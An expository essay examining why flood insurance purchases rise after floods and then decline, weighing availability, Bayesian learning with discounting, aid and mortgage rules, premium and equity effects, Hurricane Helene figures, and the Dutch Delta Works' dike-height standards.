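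Poverty alone cannot explain why insurance purchases rise after a flood and then fall, because something has to change between the year a household buys insurance and the year it stops. If the premium and the household's income are the same in both years, the most likely change is in how much the household thinks the insurance is worth. Some households do lose income or face a higher premium, but there is no obvious reason for this to happen on a regular schedule in flooded towns.

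Kunreuther and his co-authors proposed a way to test why poor flood victims had not bought flood insurance. Under a 1974 law, these victims could receive grants that normally included a year's coverage. Those who renewed it had probably not bought insurance before out of ignorance, while those who let it lapse probably lacked the money. But on the researchers' own theory, a family might also drop the policy because a year had passed without a flood.

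### Contracts that outlast the memory

If people lose interest within a few years, one remedy is to ask them to renew their insurance less often. In *Long-Term Property Insurance*, Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2010) proposed policies lasting 5, 10 or even 20 years, with a price that is either fixed or adjusted at set intervals. The policy would be tied to the property and pass to the buyer if the house was sold. Owners who went several years without a flood would not face a decision about renewing until the contract ended.

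A longer contract could also change how large the risk seems. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein similarly suggested in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the risk of injury on one drive is too small to worry about, but that people might wear seat belts if they thought about a lifetime of trips.

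Jaffee and colleagues also hoped to encourage people to strengthen their homes. The work costs much more than it saves on one year's premium. With a 20-year policy and a 20-year home improvement loan, the owner could put each year's premium savings toward that year's loan payment. They took mortgages as a precedent, since American home loans ran for one to three years in the 1920s and now commonly run for thirty.

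They wanted the federal flood program to offer long contracts first, because private insurers would need approval from regulators in 50 states. The program has not done this, and its standard policy still lasts one year. The closest thing to a trial is the three-year group insurance that FEMA gave to some Texas households after Hurricane Harvey. Those households did not choose the policies, so the episode is not evidence of whether people would sign up and pay for a long contract. A buyer might well hesitate to commit for ten years, and an insurer that fixed its price would have to charge for the possibility that the risk will grow.

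### What the view predicts

If availability drives the response, how long it lasts should depend on how vivid the disaster was and how often people are reminded of it, not on the size of the risk. Two towns with the same chance of flooding should behave differently if one town's flood killed people and the other's only closed roads. Residents of a high-risk town that hasn't flooded recently should let their insurance lapse about as fast as residents of a safer town.

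Demand for insurance does not always follow risk. Many travelers have bought flight insurance even though it costs considerably more than ordinary life insurance, while few Californians in the 1970s insured against earthquakes, which were a more likely danger. Plane crashes get a lot of publicity, and airports sold flight insurance to people about to board.

Plain information has a poor record, so the prediction about reminders needs a qualification. Officials circulated floodplain maps in Topeka, Kansas, but the maps barely changed how residents saw the problem. Eight months after the San Fernando earthquake, the Insurance Company of North America advertised earthquake insurance in California's major newspapers and on television, and its agents mailed brochures to their customers. The company sold 61 policies the next month and an average of 17 a month after that. A reminder probably has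 to bring back the experience of a disaster, which is why Behavioral Scientist's *The Way We Process Risks Can Keep Us in Harm’s Way* recommends comparing an approaching storm with Harvey or Sandy.

The figures on policy tenure give the view mixed support. Nationally, tenure did not differ between high-risk and other areas, which fits the view, but the Connecticut results do not. People with very large claims also dropped their policies early, though they presumably had the most vivid memories. Some of them, however, may have had no habitable house left to insure.

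## The view that people learn from a short record

A homeowner who buys flood insurance after a flood and drops it after some dry years may be revising her estimate of the risk from only a few years of evidence about her river, rather than forgetting the flood. Economists call this kind of revision Bayesian learning. Gallagher argues that it can explain the rise and fall in insurance, but only if people ignore or play down much of the local flood history.

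### How a flood changes an estimate

Bayes' law is a rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Learning*, write it as follows:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the probability of A before we observe B, and P(A|B) is its probability once B has happened. P(B|A) is the probability of observing B if A is true, and P(B) is the overall probability of observing B.

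Suppose a new resident thinks that her river floods in either 10% of years or 2% of years, and finds the two equally likely. Her estimate of the chance of a flood this year is the average, 6%. Then the river floods. The probability that she lives on the more dangerous kind of river is now (0.10 × 0.5)/0.06, or 83%, and her estimate for next year rises to 8.7%. If next year is dry, the estimate falls only to 8.6%, because a dry year is almost as likely on one kind of river as on the other. It would take 19 dry years in a row to bring her estimate back to 6%.

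Protective behavior should therefore rise sharply and then fall slowly even if people reason perfectly well. But this view does not easily explain how quickly the behavior falls.

### An estimate from the flood record

A real resident need not choose between two possibilities, since the yearly chance of a flood could be anything from 0 to 100%. Gallagher uses the Beta-Bernoulli model, which allows for all of these values. "Bernoulli" refers to an event that either happens or doesn't happen in each period, and "Beta" to the family of curves that describes how likely the homeowner thinks each possible chance is. The model gives a simple formula for her estimate of the yearly chance of a flood:

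estimate = (S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here *t* is the number of years on record and *S* is the number of those years with a flood. The constants α and β describe what she believed before she looked at the record. She starts as if she had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one, so her first estimate is α/(α + β). The larger α and β are, the more evidence it takes to change her belief. Each flood year adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, while each year without a flood adds one only to the bottom.

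With α = 1 and β = 9, the starting estimate is 10%. After 50 years with five floods, the estimate is (5 + 1)/(50 + 10), still 10%. A new flood raises it to 7/61, or 11.5%, and three dry years then lower it to 7/64, or 10.9%. The new flood makes little difference because the homeowner weighs it against 50 earlier years.

### Counting older floods for less

Discounting past evidence means giving older events less weight than recent ones. In the version of the model with discounting, a flood *k* years ago counts as δ^*k* of a flood, where δ is usually a number between 0 and 1. Dry years lose weight in the same way. With δ = 0.9, a flood ten years ago counts as about a third of a flood, and one 50 years ago counts for almost nothing. The weights of all the years in a long record add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, so the homeowner learns no more from even a very long record than she would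 from ten years at full weight.

Suppose her past floods, with their reduced weights, add up to one flood. Her estimate is then (1 + 1)/(10 + 10), which is 10% again. When a new flood comes, the combined weight of the old ones falls to 0.9 and the new one adds 1, so the estimate rises to 2.9/20, or 14.5%. Three dry years later it is 11.9%. With discounting, the estimate rises by 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.5, then falls by 2.6 points in three years instead of 0.5.

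Part of this fall is unrelated to the flood, because a dry year also lowers the estimate in towns that have not flooded. An event study removes that part by comparing flooded towns with similar towns that did not flood. The table makes the same comparison for two towns with identical histories, one of which then floods while the other stays dry.

| | Full record, flooded town | Full record, dry town | δ = 0.9, flooded town | δ = 0.9, dry town |
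|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the flood | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Year of the flood | 11.5% | 9.8% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Three years later | 10.9% | 9.4% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Nine years later | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 6.7% |

With the full record, the gap between the two towns starts at 1.6 percentage points and is still 1.4 points nine years later. It would take 61 years to halve. With δ = 0.9, the gap starts at 5 points and shrinks by a tenth every year, which leaves 1.9 points after nine years. It halves every ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) = 6.6 years.

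Running the same calculation backwards gives the length of record people would have to be using. If insurance changes in proportion to the estimated risk, the half-life of about four years implied by Gallagher's event study requires a δ of about 0.84, which is equivalent to roughly six years of evidence. The two-year half-life implied by Choi and colleagues' results for voluntary purchases requires a δ of about 0.71, or about three and a half years of evidence. These figures are rough, but in both cases residents would be using only a small part of their town's history.

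### Simulating what homeowners would believe

Gallagher tested the model against the insurance data. He took each county's declared floods since 1958 and calculated how a homeowner there would have estimated the flood risk each year, for values of δ from 0 to 1.05. (A value above 1 gives older floods more weight than recent ones.) He then put these estimates into his event-study equation in place of the number of years since a flood, and kept the set that best accounted for take-up. He also checked whether the estimates rose and fell around a flood the same way take-up did.

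The answer could depend on what homeowners believed at first, so he tried several starting points. In some simulations they began with the average flood risk of counties across the nation or their state. In others they began with their own county's average, and he varied how firmly they believed it. None of the simulations that began with the county's own average matched the data when α was above 10. In a county that floods one year in ten, an α of 10 goes with a β of 90, which makes the homeowner as sure of the risk as if she had watched the river for a century, so she would barely react to one more flood.

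The full-record model generally predicted a smaller jump and a slower decline than those in the data, and it could not match both at once. Whenever a set of starting beliefs gave an acceptable fit, the best δ was below 1.

The slow decline is much stronger evidence against the full-record model than the small jump is. In the worked example, the homeowner with a full record raises her estimate from 10% to 11.5%. That 15% increase might seem more than enough to explain a 9% rise in insurance. A rarer hazard would produce a larger jump. Declared floods are common, but a homeowner may count only those that reached her own street. If she knows of one flood in 100 years, a second doubles her estimate from 1% to 2%, so a large response can be sensible even for someone who remembers everything.

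But after nine more dry years, the same homeowner would still put the risk at 1.8%, twice the estimate of a similar homeowner whose street had not flooded, so she would have almost no reason to drop her policy. Yet the observed rise in insurance was no longer detectable by then.

A δ below 1 describes this pattern but does not explain it. Homeowners may learn about a flood and then forget it. They may remember it but wrongly believe that old floods are poor evidence of the present risk, perhaps because they did not live through them. Or they may find it too much trouble to look up past floods. Gallagher accepts that his results also fit availability, which does not involve estimating a probability from evidence.

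### Residents who know only their own years

Insurance could rise and fall after a flood without anyone forgetting, if people who saw it move away and newcomers don't know about it. Gallagher built another version of the model in which residents know only about floods that happened while they lived in the county. He used tax records to estimate migration between counties, which averaged 5.5% a year from 1980 to 2007, and from this worked out how long residents of a typical community would have lived there. The best fit still had δ below 1, but for many of the starting beliefs he could no longer reject a δ of exactly 1, which would mean that residents remember everything they have seen.

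If 5.5% of residents leave each year and newcomers replace them, 60% of those who saw a flood are still there nine years later. The estimates of those who stay also fall, because they too have short records, and each dry year has a larger effect on a short record than on a long one. Suppose that everyone in a town had lived there for five years when it flooded, and that they began with α = 1 and β = 9. The flood would put their estimate 6.3 percentage points above that of similar people in a dry town. After nine dry years, the gap would be 4 points among those who stayed and zero among those who arrived later. The average gap would be 2.4 points, so more than 60% of the original effect would have disappeared.

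Newcomers probably learn something about the flood from their neighbors, the seller or high-water marks on local buildings. But if they give it much less weight than the people who lived through it, the town's average response will still fall as newcomers replace those residents. Gallagher's evidence on migration is mixed. The extra insurance disappeared faster in growing communities, but he could not see which policies ended because their holders had moved.

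### Stock returns and a cancer cluster

Research outside flood insurance also supports the idea that people learn mainly from their own lives. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks, put less of their money into them if they did, and expected lower future returns. People who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds.

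Malmendier and Nagel's method separates experience from current conditions. In any one year, a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old face the same market and can read the same history of stock prices, but they have lived through different parts of it. If people used the whole published record, the parts they lived through should make no difference. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age, survey year and household characteristics, so neither a general caution among old people nor a bad year for everyone should explain the result.

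They also found that recent returns had stronger effects than earlier ones, which supports discounting. But the effect of early experiences lasted far longer than the response to a flood. According to NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, these experiences leave an impression that "fades away only very slowly".

If discounting came from a fixed limit on human memory, the fading should take about as long in both cases. Part of the difference may arise because someone frightened away from stocks by a crash can stay out of the market for decades by doing nothing, whereas a flood policy ends unless its holder pays again. If so, estimates of δ based on insurance purchases reflect the design of the contract as well as how people learn.

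The full-record model, in which buyers give every case its full weight, could account for the fall in home prices during a well-known cluster of childhood leukemia in Churchill County, Nevada. Doctors diagnosed 11 cases there between 1999 and 2001, in a population of 23,982, according to *Probability estimates for the unique childhood leukemia cluster in Fallon, Nevada* (Steinmaus, Lu and colleagues, 2004). *The Effect of Health Risk on Housing Values* (Davis, 2004) uses home sales in Churchill and Lyon Counties from 1990 to 2003 and reports that prices fell as the cases mounted.

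Gallagher suggests that the length of the record explains why Davis's result differs from his own. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, while a town's floods are spread over decades, and people seem less able to use information from long ago. This is plausible. Davis's result shows that people can respond sensibly to a burst of new evidence, but the Nevada cases are also a weak test of whether people discount old evidence. With δ = 0.9, a case from three years earlier still counts as 0.73 of a case, while a flood from 40 years earlier counts as less than 0.02 of a flood. Someone who discounted the past would therefore have reacted to the cluster much as someone who didn't. Davis's sales data also end two years after 2001, which left little time for any decline to appear.

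### When older floods should count for less

If the risk from a river never changes, a flood in 1965 is as informative as one in 2005, and discounting it discards evidence. Gallagher thinks this is likely to make homeowners underestimate their risk and buy too little insurance. In the worked example, the true risk is 10% throughout, but a homeowner with δ = 0.9 puts it at 14.5% just after the flood and at 6.2% after 20 dry years. Her estimates average 10% over a long period, so the error is mainly one of timing. They would be too low on average if her starting belief were too low, because the equivalent of only ten years of records could never fully correct it.

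The river is as likely to flood in the twentieth dry year as in the first, and by then the homeowner may have no policy to cover the damage. But even a homeowner with a perfect estimate of the risk might decline to buy. Most customers in the period Gallagher studied paid 30–40% more than the damage the program expected to their homes, so insurance was worth buying only for people willing to pay extra for protection against a large loss.

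Discounting could also make sense if old records are hard to find, for example if learning about earlier floods would take several days in a county archive. This defense is not very convincing for American floods, because engineers have already summarized the record in maps that show where each house stands relative to the floodplain. Towns display the maps publicly, and buyers of homes in the 100-year floodplain receive documents about their flood zone. Gallagher also cites research showing that houses inside the floodplain sell for different prices than similar houses outside it, so buyers evidently know where the boundary is.

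People do use official estimates of other risks. Viscusi, Gayer and Hamilton (2000), in *Private Values of Risk Tradeoffs at Superfund Sites*, studied house prices near hazardous-waste sites in the federal cleanup program. Residents were willing to pay less to avoid the cancer risk after the Environmental Protection Agency published its assessment of a site than they were before. The assessments seem to have reassured them. A new report on a particular site may get more attention than a map that has hung in the town hall for 20 years.

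Cai and Song (2015), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions*, compared the effects of information and experience. Playing an insurance game with simulated disasters raised farmers' purchases of real weather insurance by 46%. Telling farmers the probability of a disaster also had a strong effect, and when farmers received both treatments, this information made more difference than the disasters they had experienced in the game. Flood maps may therefore work badly partly because a colored zone doesn't show a homeowner her chance of a flood as a number.

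However, the farmers bought more insurance after playing the game even though it did not change how likely they thought a disaster was. The learning view does not easily explain this result. Experience can evidently change behavior without changing people's estimates of the risk, and a model that infers beliefs from insurance purchases will wrongly count that effect as learning.

Discounting older floods makes the most sense when the risk is changing. If a new suburb paves over the fields upstream, the river no longer behaves as it did in earlier records, so recent floods deserve more weight. How much more depends on how fast the risk is changing. A δ of 0.84 gives a ten-year-old flood less than a fifth of the weight of a new one, which would be sensible only if the river had changed a great deal in a decade.

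Gallagher assumes that each community's flood risk stayed constant from 1958 to 2007. He finds that one flood does not make another more likely the next year, but the risk could still have drifted over several decades. He also points out that FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which drew the flood maps, had changed very few of them since the 1970s and early 1980s. But an agency may leave a map unchanged because it lacks the money to redraw it, so an old map is weak evidence that the river has stayed the same.

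Mulder (2021) notes in *Mismeasuring Risk* that the flood program itself has since begun to use newer data and models to set its premiums. Where the official map is out of date, a recent flood may be a homeowner's best evidence of her risk, and she would be right to give it more weight than the map.

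## The view that rules and prices drive the numbers

The number of flood insurance policies in a town could rise and fall after a flood even if residents' views of the flood risk didn't change. A household may buy a policy because it can't receive disaster aid without one, then drop it because nobody checks that it still has one or because the premium has gone up.

### Required and voluntary purchases after hurricanes

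Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, separated the flood insurance policies that disaster aid required from the rest, using federal policy records from 2001 to 2010 for all the states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Take-up rose by 7.2% in a county if the center of at least one hurricane had passed through it in the previous year. The effect was gone by three years after the storm.

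A disaster declaration for a flood had a similar effect, raising take-up by 6.7%. When a declaration included grants to households, take-up rose by 5%. When Kousky accounted for the policies that the aid rules required, hurricanes raised voluntary purchases by only 1.5%. This suggests that the rules required about four-fifths of the extra policies, though the comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate versions of her model.

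"Voluntary" here means only that disaster aid did not require the policy. Mortgage lenders may have required some of these buyers to insure, in which case 1.5% overstates how many bought by choice. But some families who had to insure would have done so anyway after seeing their own house flood. The 1.5% therefore does not measure how many people changed their minds.

Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2013), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?*, found a weaker effect in Florida. Aid slightly raised take-up, but had no effect once they excluded the policies that recipients were required to buy. FEMA made just under 15,300 flood-related grants to Florida households from 2000 to 2009, and the state had 2.14 million federal flood policies at the end of that period. Even if every grant had added a lasting policy, the total would have risen by only 0.7%.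 The aid rule can produce a large spike only where many households receive aid at once or few were insured before.

Aid also affected how much insurance people bought, which a count of policies doesn't measure. Each extra $1,000 in the average grant reduced average coverage by $5,322 to $6,350. The amount of aid may itself depend on an area's wealth or existing insurance, so Kousky and colleagues used variation in aid that came from politics, such as larger payments to closely contested counties in election years.

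### How the two requirements work

When a disaster declaration includes help for households, owners in high-risk areas must buy flood insurance to receive a FEMA grant. The same condition applies to low-interest disaster loans from the Small Business Administration. The grant is meant only to make a primary residence safe to live in, and owners who already have insurance must claim on it first because FEMA will not pay for damage that insurance covers.

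The owner must then keep the house insured, but the penalty for dropping the policy may not come for years, or ever if the house doesn't flood again. Sara Morris of Vermont faced it only after another flood, when FEMA refused to help her.

Under the mortgage requirement, someone buying a house in the floodplain with a loan that the rule covers must have flood insurance before the sale can close. Lenders enforce this rule, not FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025). A year later, the borrower is no longer under pressure to stay insured unless the lender checks for a renewal. Gallagher notes that the rule is not widely enforced.

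Weak enforcement of insurance requirements can produce the same decline in coverage as forgetting. Suppose 100 families buy flood insurance after a flood because their grants require it, and a third of those still insured drop out each year because nobody checks. About 67 will be insured after one year, 44 after two and 30 after three. A researcher who sees only these counts would find a half-life of 1.7 years and might conclude that memories of the flood had faded, even if every family still remembered it.

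### Are 97% of buyers volunteers?

Gallagher calculated that 97% of homeowners with flood insurance bought it by choice. This can be consistent with Kousky's result, because his figure covers all policyholders, while hers covers only the policies added after a hurricane. Suppose a town has 1,000 policies, 30 of them required. After a hurricane, residents buy 72 more, 57 of them because disaster aid requires it. Then 92% of the 1,072 policies are voluntary, although most of the new ones are not. Gallagher also gives the 97% figure in a note on the mortgage rule, so it may not account for policies that the aid rule requires.

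His other results are better evidence against Kousky's explanation. He grouped floods by their cost per resident, measured by federal aid, and found no significant difference in how much insurance people bought after cheap and expensive floods. If aid drove the spike, more generous aid should have produced a larger one. The test is crude, because most federal disaster aid goes to local governments and not to households. Also, where insurance is rare, a few grants can produce a 9% rise. A town of 4,000 homes with 3.9% of them insured has 156 policies, so 14 grants to uninsured owners in the floodplain could be enough.

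People also bought more insurance in towns that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. Take-up in these towns rose by roughly 3%, about a third of the increase in the flooded town. The aid rule can't explain this rise, because these towns had no flood damage to repair. The rise is also twice as large as Kousky's estimate of voluntary purchases in counties that hurricanes had hit directly.

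Choi and colleagues found a 7% rise where insurance is voluntary. *What's at Stake?* (Liao and Mulder, 2024) reports that about 40% of policies in an average metropolitan area are outside the floodplain. A 7% rise among those policies would add about 2.8% to the total, which is closer to Kousky's estimate than 7% is. The aid rule probably explains much of the spike after coastal hurricanes, but Gallagher's evidence from dry towns makes it unlikely that rules explain the whole response to floods.

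The rules view also predicts that required flood insurance policies will disappear faster than voluntary ones if nobody enforces the requirement. Petkov and Ortega found this pattern in New York after Sandy, where the increase in policies lasted three years inside the floodplain and far longer just outside it. But the increase outside was large and voluntary, which is also evidence that people sometimes change their minds for a long time.

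### What higher premiums do

Risk Rating 2.0, the flood insurance pricing reform of 2021–22, shows how people respond when premiums rise. New customers paid the full risk-based price from October 2021. Most existing customers began moving towards it in April 2022, with increases capped at 18% a year.

Gourevitch and colleagues sorted zip codes into four groups by how much the median premium would eventually rise. The reform affected every area, so they used the group with the smallest increases, 0–8%, as the comparison. They also compared zip codes within the same county and month, which should remove the effect of a local flood. The table gives the change in policies by October 2024 relative to the comparison group.

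| Eventual rise in the median premium | New policies | Existing policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −9% |
| Over 94% | −39% | −13% |

Poorer areas responded more strongly. Where premiums were due to rise the most, new policies fell by 60% in the lowest-income quarter of zip codes and by 32% in the highest-income quarter. This fits the view that some households want insurance but can't afford it.

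The reform also provides a test of how well lenders enforce the mortgage rule. If they enforced it well, homeowners inside the floodplain should have been less likely than those outside to drop their insurance when the price rose. Gourevitch and colleagues mostly found no significant difference between policies inside and outside the floodplain. They suggest that lenders enforce the rule inconsistently, or that more floodplain homeowners now have no federally backed mortgage.

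The cap on annual increases can make a response to price look like a slow loss of interest. At 18% a year, a premium takes just over four years to double. A household that bought insurance after a flood in 2019 might renew in 2022 and 2023 but let the policy lapse in 2025, when the premium became too high. In a chart of policies by years since the flood, such lapses would look like decay.

Price is a much weaker explanation for the decay that Gallagher measured, because premiums barely rose in the years he studied. Flooded and dry towns also faced the same national rates, so comparing them would remove most of the effect of any increase. Even after 2021, most existing customers stayed. Gourevitch and colleagues conclude that demand is not very sensitive to price and that poor information and psychological biases also keep take-up low.

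### When the house is worth less than the loan

Homeowners with little equity have less reason to insure. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, its owner owes $290,000, and a flood does $100,000 of damage. An uninsured owner could stop paying the mortgage and leave the damaged house to the lender. She would lose $10,000 of equity, her home and her good credit, but she would avoid paying for the repairs. If she owed only $100,000, walking away would cost her $200,000 of equity, so she would be better off repairing the house and have more reason to insure it.

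Liao and Mulder tested whether home prices affect flood insurance take-up, using the housing boom and bust of the 2000s in 267 metropolitan areas. Home prices suddenly began rising faster in some areas between 2003 and 2005 but rose smoothly in others. Flood insurance grew faster in the areas with large booms, then more slowly there when prices fell. Liao and Mulder estimate that a 10% rise in home prices increased take-up by about 3%. Home prices did not affect premiums, so a change in the cost of insurance can't explain the increase.

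The details fit the idea that default substitutes for insurance. The effect was stronger in states where foreclosure laws made default less damaging to the borrower. In the bust, take-up fell most among homes built at the peak of the boom, whose owners tended to have large loans and little equity. Liao and Mulder found little evidence that the main cause was people feeling poorer or running short of cash.

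National home prices peaked around 2007 and fell until 2012, so many people who bought insurance after Hurricane Katrina soon lost equity. By Liao and Mulder's estimate, a 30% fall in prices would reduce take-up by about 10%, as large as the whole spike Gallagher found. Falling equity could also help explain why people who bought policies in 2006 dropped them at a similar rate to people who bought in 2007, even though only the 2006 buyers bought in the year after Katrina.

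### Hurricane Helene

When Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, fewer than 1% of households in dozens of flooded counties in Georgia and the Carolinas had federal flood insurance, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Helene Survivors Face a Second Disaster*. Using FEMA's records, MoneyGeek's *Only 3% of US Homes Have Federal Flood Insurance* (2026) counted 5,107 policies in 23 counties of western North Carolina on the day before the storm and 6,947 a year later, an increase of 36%. The count was 6,756 on August 31, 2026, so about 90% of the increase remained nearly two years after the storm.

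This decay is slow compared with earlier storms, but it doesn't show that people remember Helene unusually well, because some of them had to buy insurance. Renew NC, which is repairing and rebuilding homes after the storm, requires insurance on homes in flood zones (WUNC News, 2025). New customers also paid the full risk-based price from the start, so they didn't face the years of catch-up increases that older customers did.

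The state totals are even harder to interpret. The first column of figures below comes from Pimplaskar's *With National Flood Insurance Program Set to Expire*, and the second comes from MoneyGeek. Both used FEMA's data.

| State | August 2024 to August 2025 | April 2022 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | +4.4% | +4.1% |
| Georgia | −0.6% | −12.3% |
| Kentucky | +3.0% | −10.1% |
| North Carolina | +2.4% | −5.2% |
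| South Carolina | −1.5% | −4.8% |
| Tennessee | −0.2% | −16.7% |
| Virginia | −0.9% | −10.0% |

North Carolina gained 3,087 policies in the year to August 2025, then lost 3,570 between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Three-quarters of the state's policies are in its 20 coastal counties, far from the mountains that Helene flooded. The loss in 2026 was 2.7%, the same as in Tennessee, and the national count fell by roughly 2–3% over the same months. The decline in both states therefore looks more like part of a national trend, to which higher premiums probably contributed, than a result of people forgetting Helene.

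The federal program also stopped selling insurance from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because its legal authority expired during a government shutdown. Existing policies ran to the end of their one-year terms, but people whose policies expired during those 43 days could be left uninsured. Some lenders suspended their insurance requirement for homebuyers. Congress later restored the program's authority retroactively. The number of policies can therefore fall because insurance is not being sold, which could also have happened when insurers withdrew from California after the Northridge earthquake.

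The shutdown came at an especially bad time for people who had bought insurance because of Helene. With the usual 30-day wait, a policy bought in the first two weeks after the storm took effect in late October or early November 2024, so its first renewal fell during the shutdown. MoneyGeek's counts for western North Carolina come from just before the shutdown and more than nine months after it. The drop of 191 policies between the two counts could reflect the interruption, higher premiums or fading concern, and the totals alone are not enough to separate these causes.

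## The view that protection can be made to last: the Dutch Delta Works

The Netherlands began the Delta Works, a system of dams, dikes and storm barriers, after a flood in 1953 and completed the last major part, a barrier near Rotterdam, in 1997. If the Dutch response had faded with the four-year half-life of American flood insurance, it would have shrunk to about a two-thousandth of its original size over those 44 years. It may have lasted because of lock-in. Dutch households never had to decide each year whether to renew their protection, because the government had put it into law, funded it with taxes and built it in concrete.

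### The flood and the warnings before it

On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in 67 places. More than 1,800 people died there. The water covered over 150,000 hectares (about 580 square miles), destroyed some 9,000 buildings and damaged another 38,000. The mathematician David van Dantzig, whose institute in Amsterdam advised the government after the flood, put the economic loss at 1.5 to 2 billion guilders in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

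Dutch engineers had known for years that such a flood was possible. They had traditionally built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record there. In 1939 the engineer P.J. Wemelsfelder studied 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. He found that the chance of the sea exceeding a given level fell steadily as the level rose, with no sign of a maximum. On this evidence, the sea would eventually overtop any dike that only matched the record. A government committee set up in 1940 also concluded that floods had no upper limit.

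Engineers had also planned to dam some of the estuaries, but indecision and the Second World War delayed the plans. The country therefore understood the danger and had planned much of the remedy before 1953, and the flood made the government willing to pay for it.

### Forty-four years of building

Within weeks the government appointed a group of hydraulic engineers, the Delta Commission, to work out how to prevent another such disaster. The commission recommended building dams across the mouths of four of the region's six sea inlets. This would shorten the coastline, so fewer of the dikes behind the dams would need raising. The other two inlets had to stay open for ships bound for Rotterdam and Antwerp, so the dikes along them had to be raised.

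Construction began in 1954, before any law required it, with a movable barrier in the Hollandse IJssel, a river east of Rotterdam. The barrier opened in October 1958, the same year parliament passed the Delta Act, which committed the state to the whole plan. Dams closed off the Veerse Gat in 1961 and two larger inlets in 1971.

The plan also called for a solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt, and workers had built part of it when opposition grew in the early 1970s. The dam would have cut a tidal estuary off from the sea and ruined its oyster and mussel beds. Environmentalists and fishermen wanted to leave the inlet open and raise the dikes around it instead. The government eventually chose a compromise, a barrier across the remaining four kilometers with gates that stay open in normal weather and close in a storm. The barrier opened in 1986 and cost about €2.5 billion, far more than a dam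 would have.

This dispute came 20 years after the flood, and many people had a reason to want the work stopped. They changed the design and raised its price, but they still argued for dikes higher than those of 1953. The Delta Act had committed the state to protecting the area, so the argument was mostly about how to do it.

The original plan had no barrier for the Nieuwe Waterweg, the shipping channel to Rotterdam. In the mid-1980s engineers found that the dikes along it were still too low to protect the densely populated province of South Holland. There had been no new sea flood, but the dikes did not provide the protection the government had promised, so it built the Maeslant barrier between 1991 and 1997 for about €450 million. A computer closes the barrier's two 210-meter gates when the forecast water level threatens Rotterdam.

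### How high should a dike be?

In October 1953 one of the commission's advisers asked van Dantzig's institute to work out the best height for a dike. A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected loss from floods. Van Dantzig proposed choosing the height that minimizes the sum of the building cost and the expected loss.

Suppose engineers raise a dike by *X* meters. The work costs *I*₀ to start and *k* for each meter. The yearly chance of a flood falls from *p*₀ to *p*₀e^(−α*X*), where α measures how quickly the chance falls as the dike rises. Van Dantzig assumed that a flood would destroy everything behind the dike, with a total value of *V*, so the expected yearly loss is the chance of a flood multiplied by *V*.

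Later losses count for less, because money set aside today earns interest until someone needs it. If *r* is the interest rate, adding up the expected losses for all future years gives this total cost:

total cost = *I*₀ + *kX* + *p*₀*V*e^(−α*X*) / *r*

The total is lowest when the last centimeter costs exactly as much to build as it saves in expected losses. That happens at

*X* = (1/α) ln(*p*₀*V*α / (*rk*))

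The property behind the dike also becomes more valuable over time. Van Dantzig allowed for this by setting *r* to the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth.

This example uses constants from the cautious end of his estimates. The old dike has a 0.38% chance of failing each year, α is 2.6 per meter, the property is worth 10 billion guilders, each extra meter costs 42 million guilders, and *r* is 2%. The formula gives (1/2.6) × ln(118), or 1.83 meters. The table shows costs in millions of guilders, excluding the starting cost, which doesn't depend on the new dike's height.

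| Meters added | Yearly chance of a flood | Cost of added height | Expected future losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 263 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 3,500 | 42 | 141 | 183 |
| 1.83 | 1 in 31,000 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 3 | 1 in 640,000 | 126 | 1 | 127 |

Van Dantzig considered several of his constants little better than rough guesses, but errors in them have only a small effect on the best height. If the property were worth twice as much, the dike would need to be only 27 centimeters higher. His full calculation also allowed for the dikes sinking relative to the sea by perhaps 0.7 meters a century. His most pessimistic assumptions gave a height of 6.73 meters, but he thought roughly 6 meters would be safe enough. The existing dikes were about 4.25 meters high.

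He found no satisfactory way to include the value of human lives. Doubling the material losses of 1953 to account for the dead would have valued each life at around a million guilders, far more than he thought a government could accept as a general rule. But any sum that seemed acceptable would barely have raised the dikes. He doubled the value of the property in his estimate anyway, and wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the figure.

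### From a calculation to a legal standard

In its final report in 1960, the Delta Commission recommended that the dikes of central Holland withstand a water level that the sea would exceed only once in 10,000 years on average. At Hook of Holland this was about 5 meters. This figure is not directly comparable with van Dantzig's 6 meters, the level at which he assumed the dike would break, because a dike that can safely withstand one level will usually hold somewhat above it. Less populated coasts received lower standards. The Flood Defences Act of 1996 made such standards legally binding across the country, so a dike could fail a legal test even if the people living behind it were not worried.

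Eijgenraam (2006), however, argued in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the standards in the act rested on an incomplete and incorrect way of weighing costs against damage. Van Dantzig's solution returns the dike to the same chance of flooding after each round of work, but the same flood destroys more as the economy grows. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam showed that the government should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, so the chance of a flood has to fall as the country gets richer.

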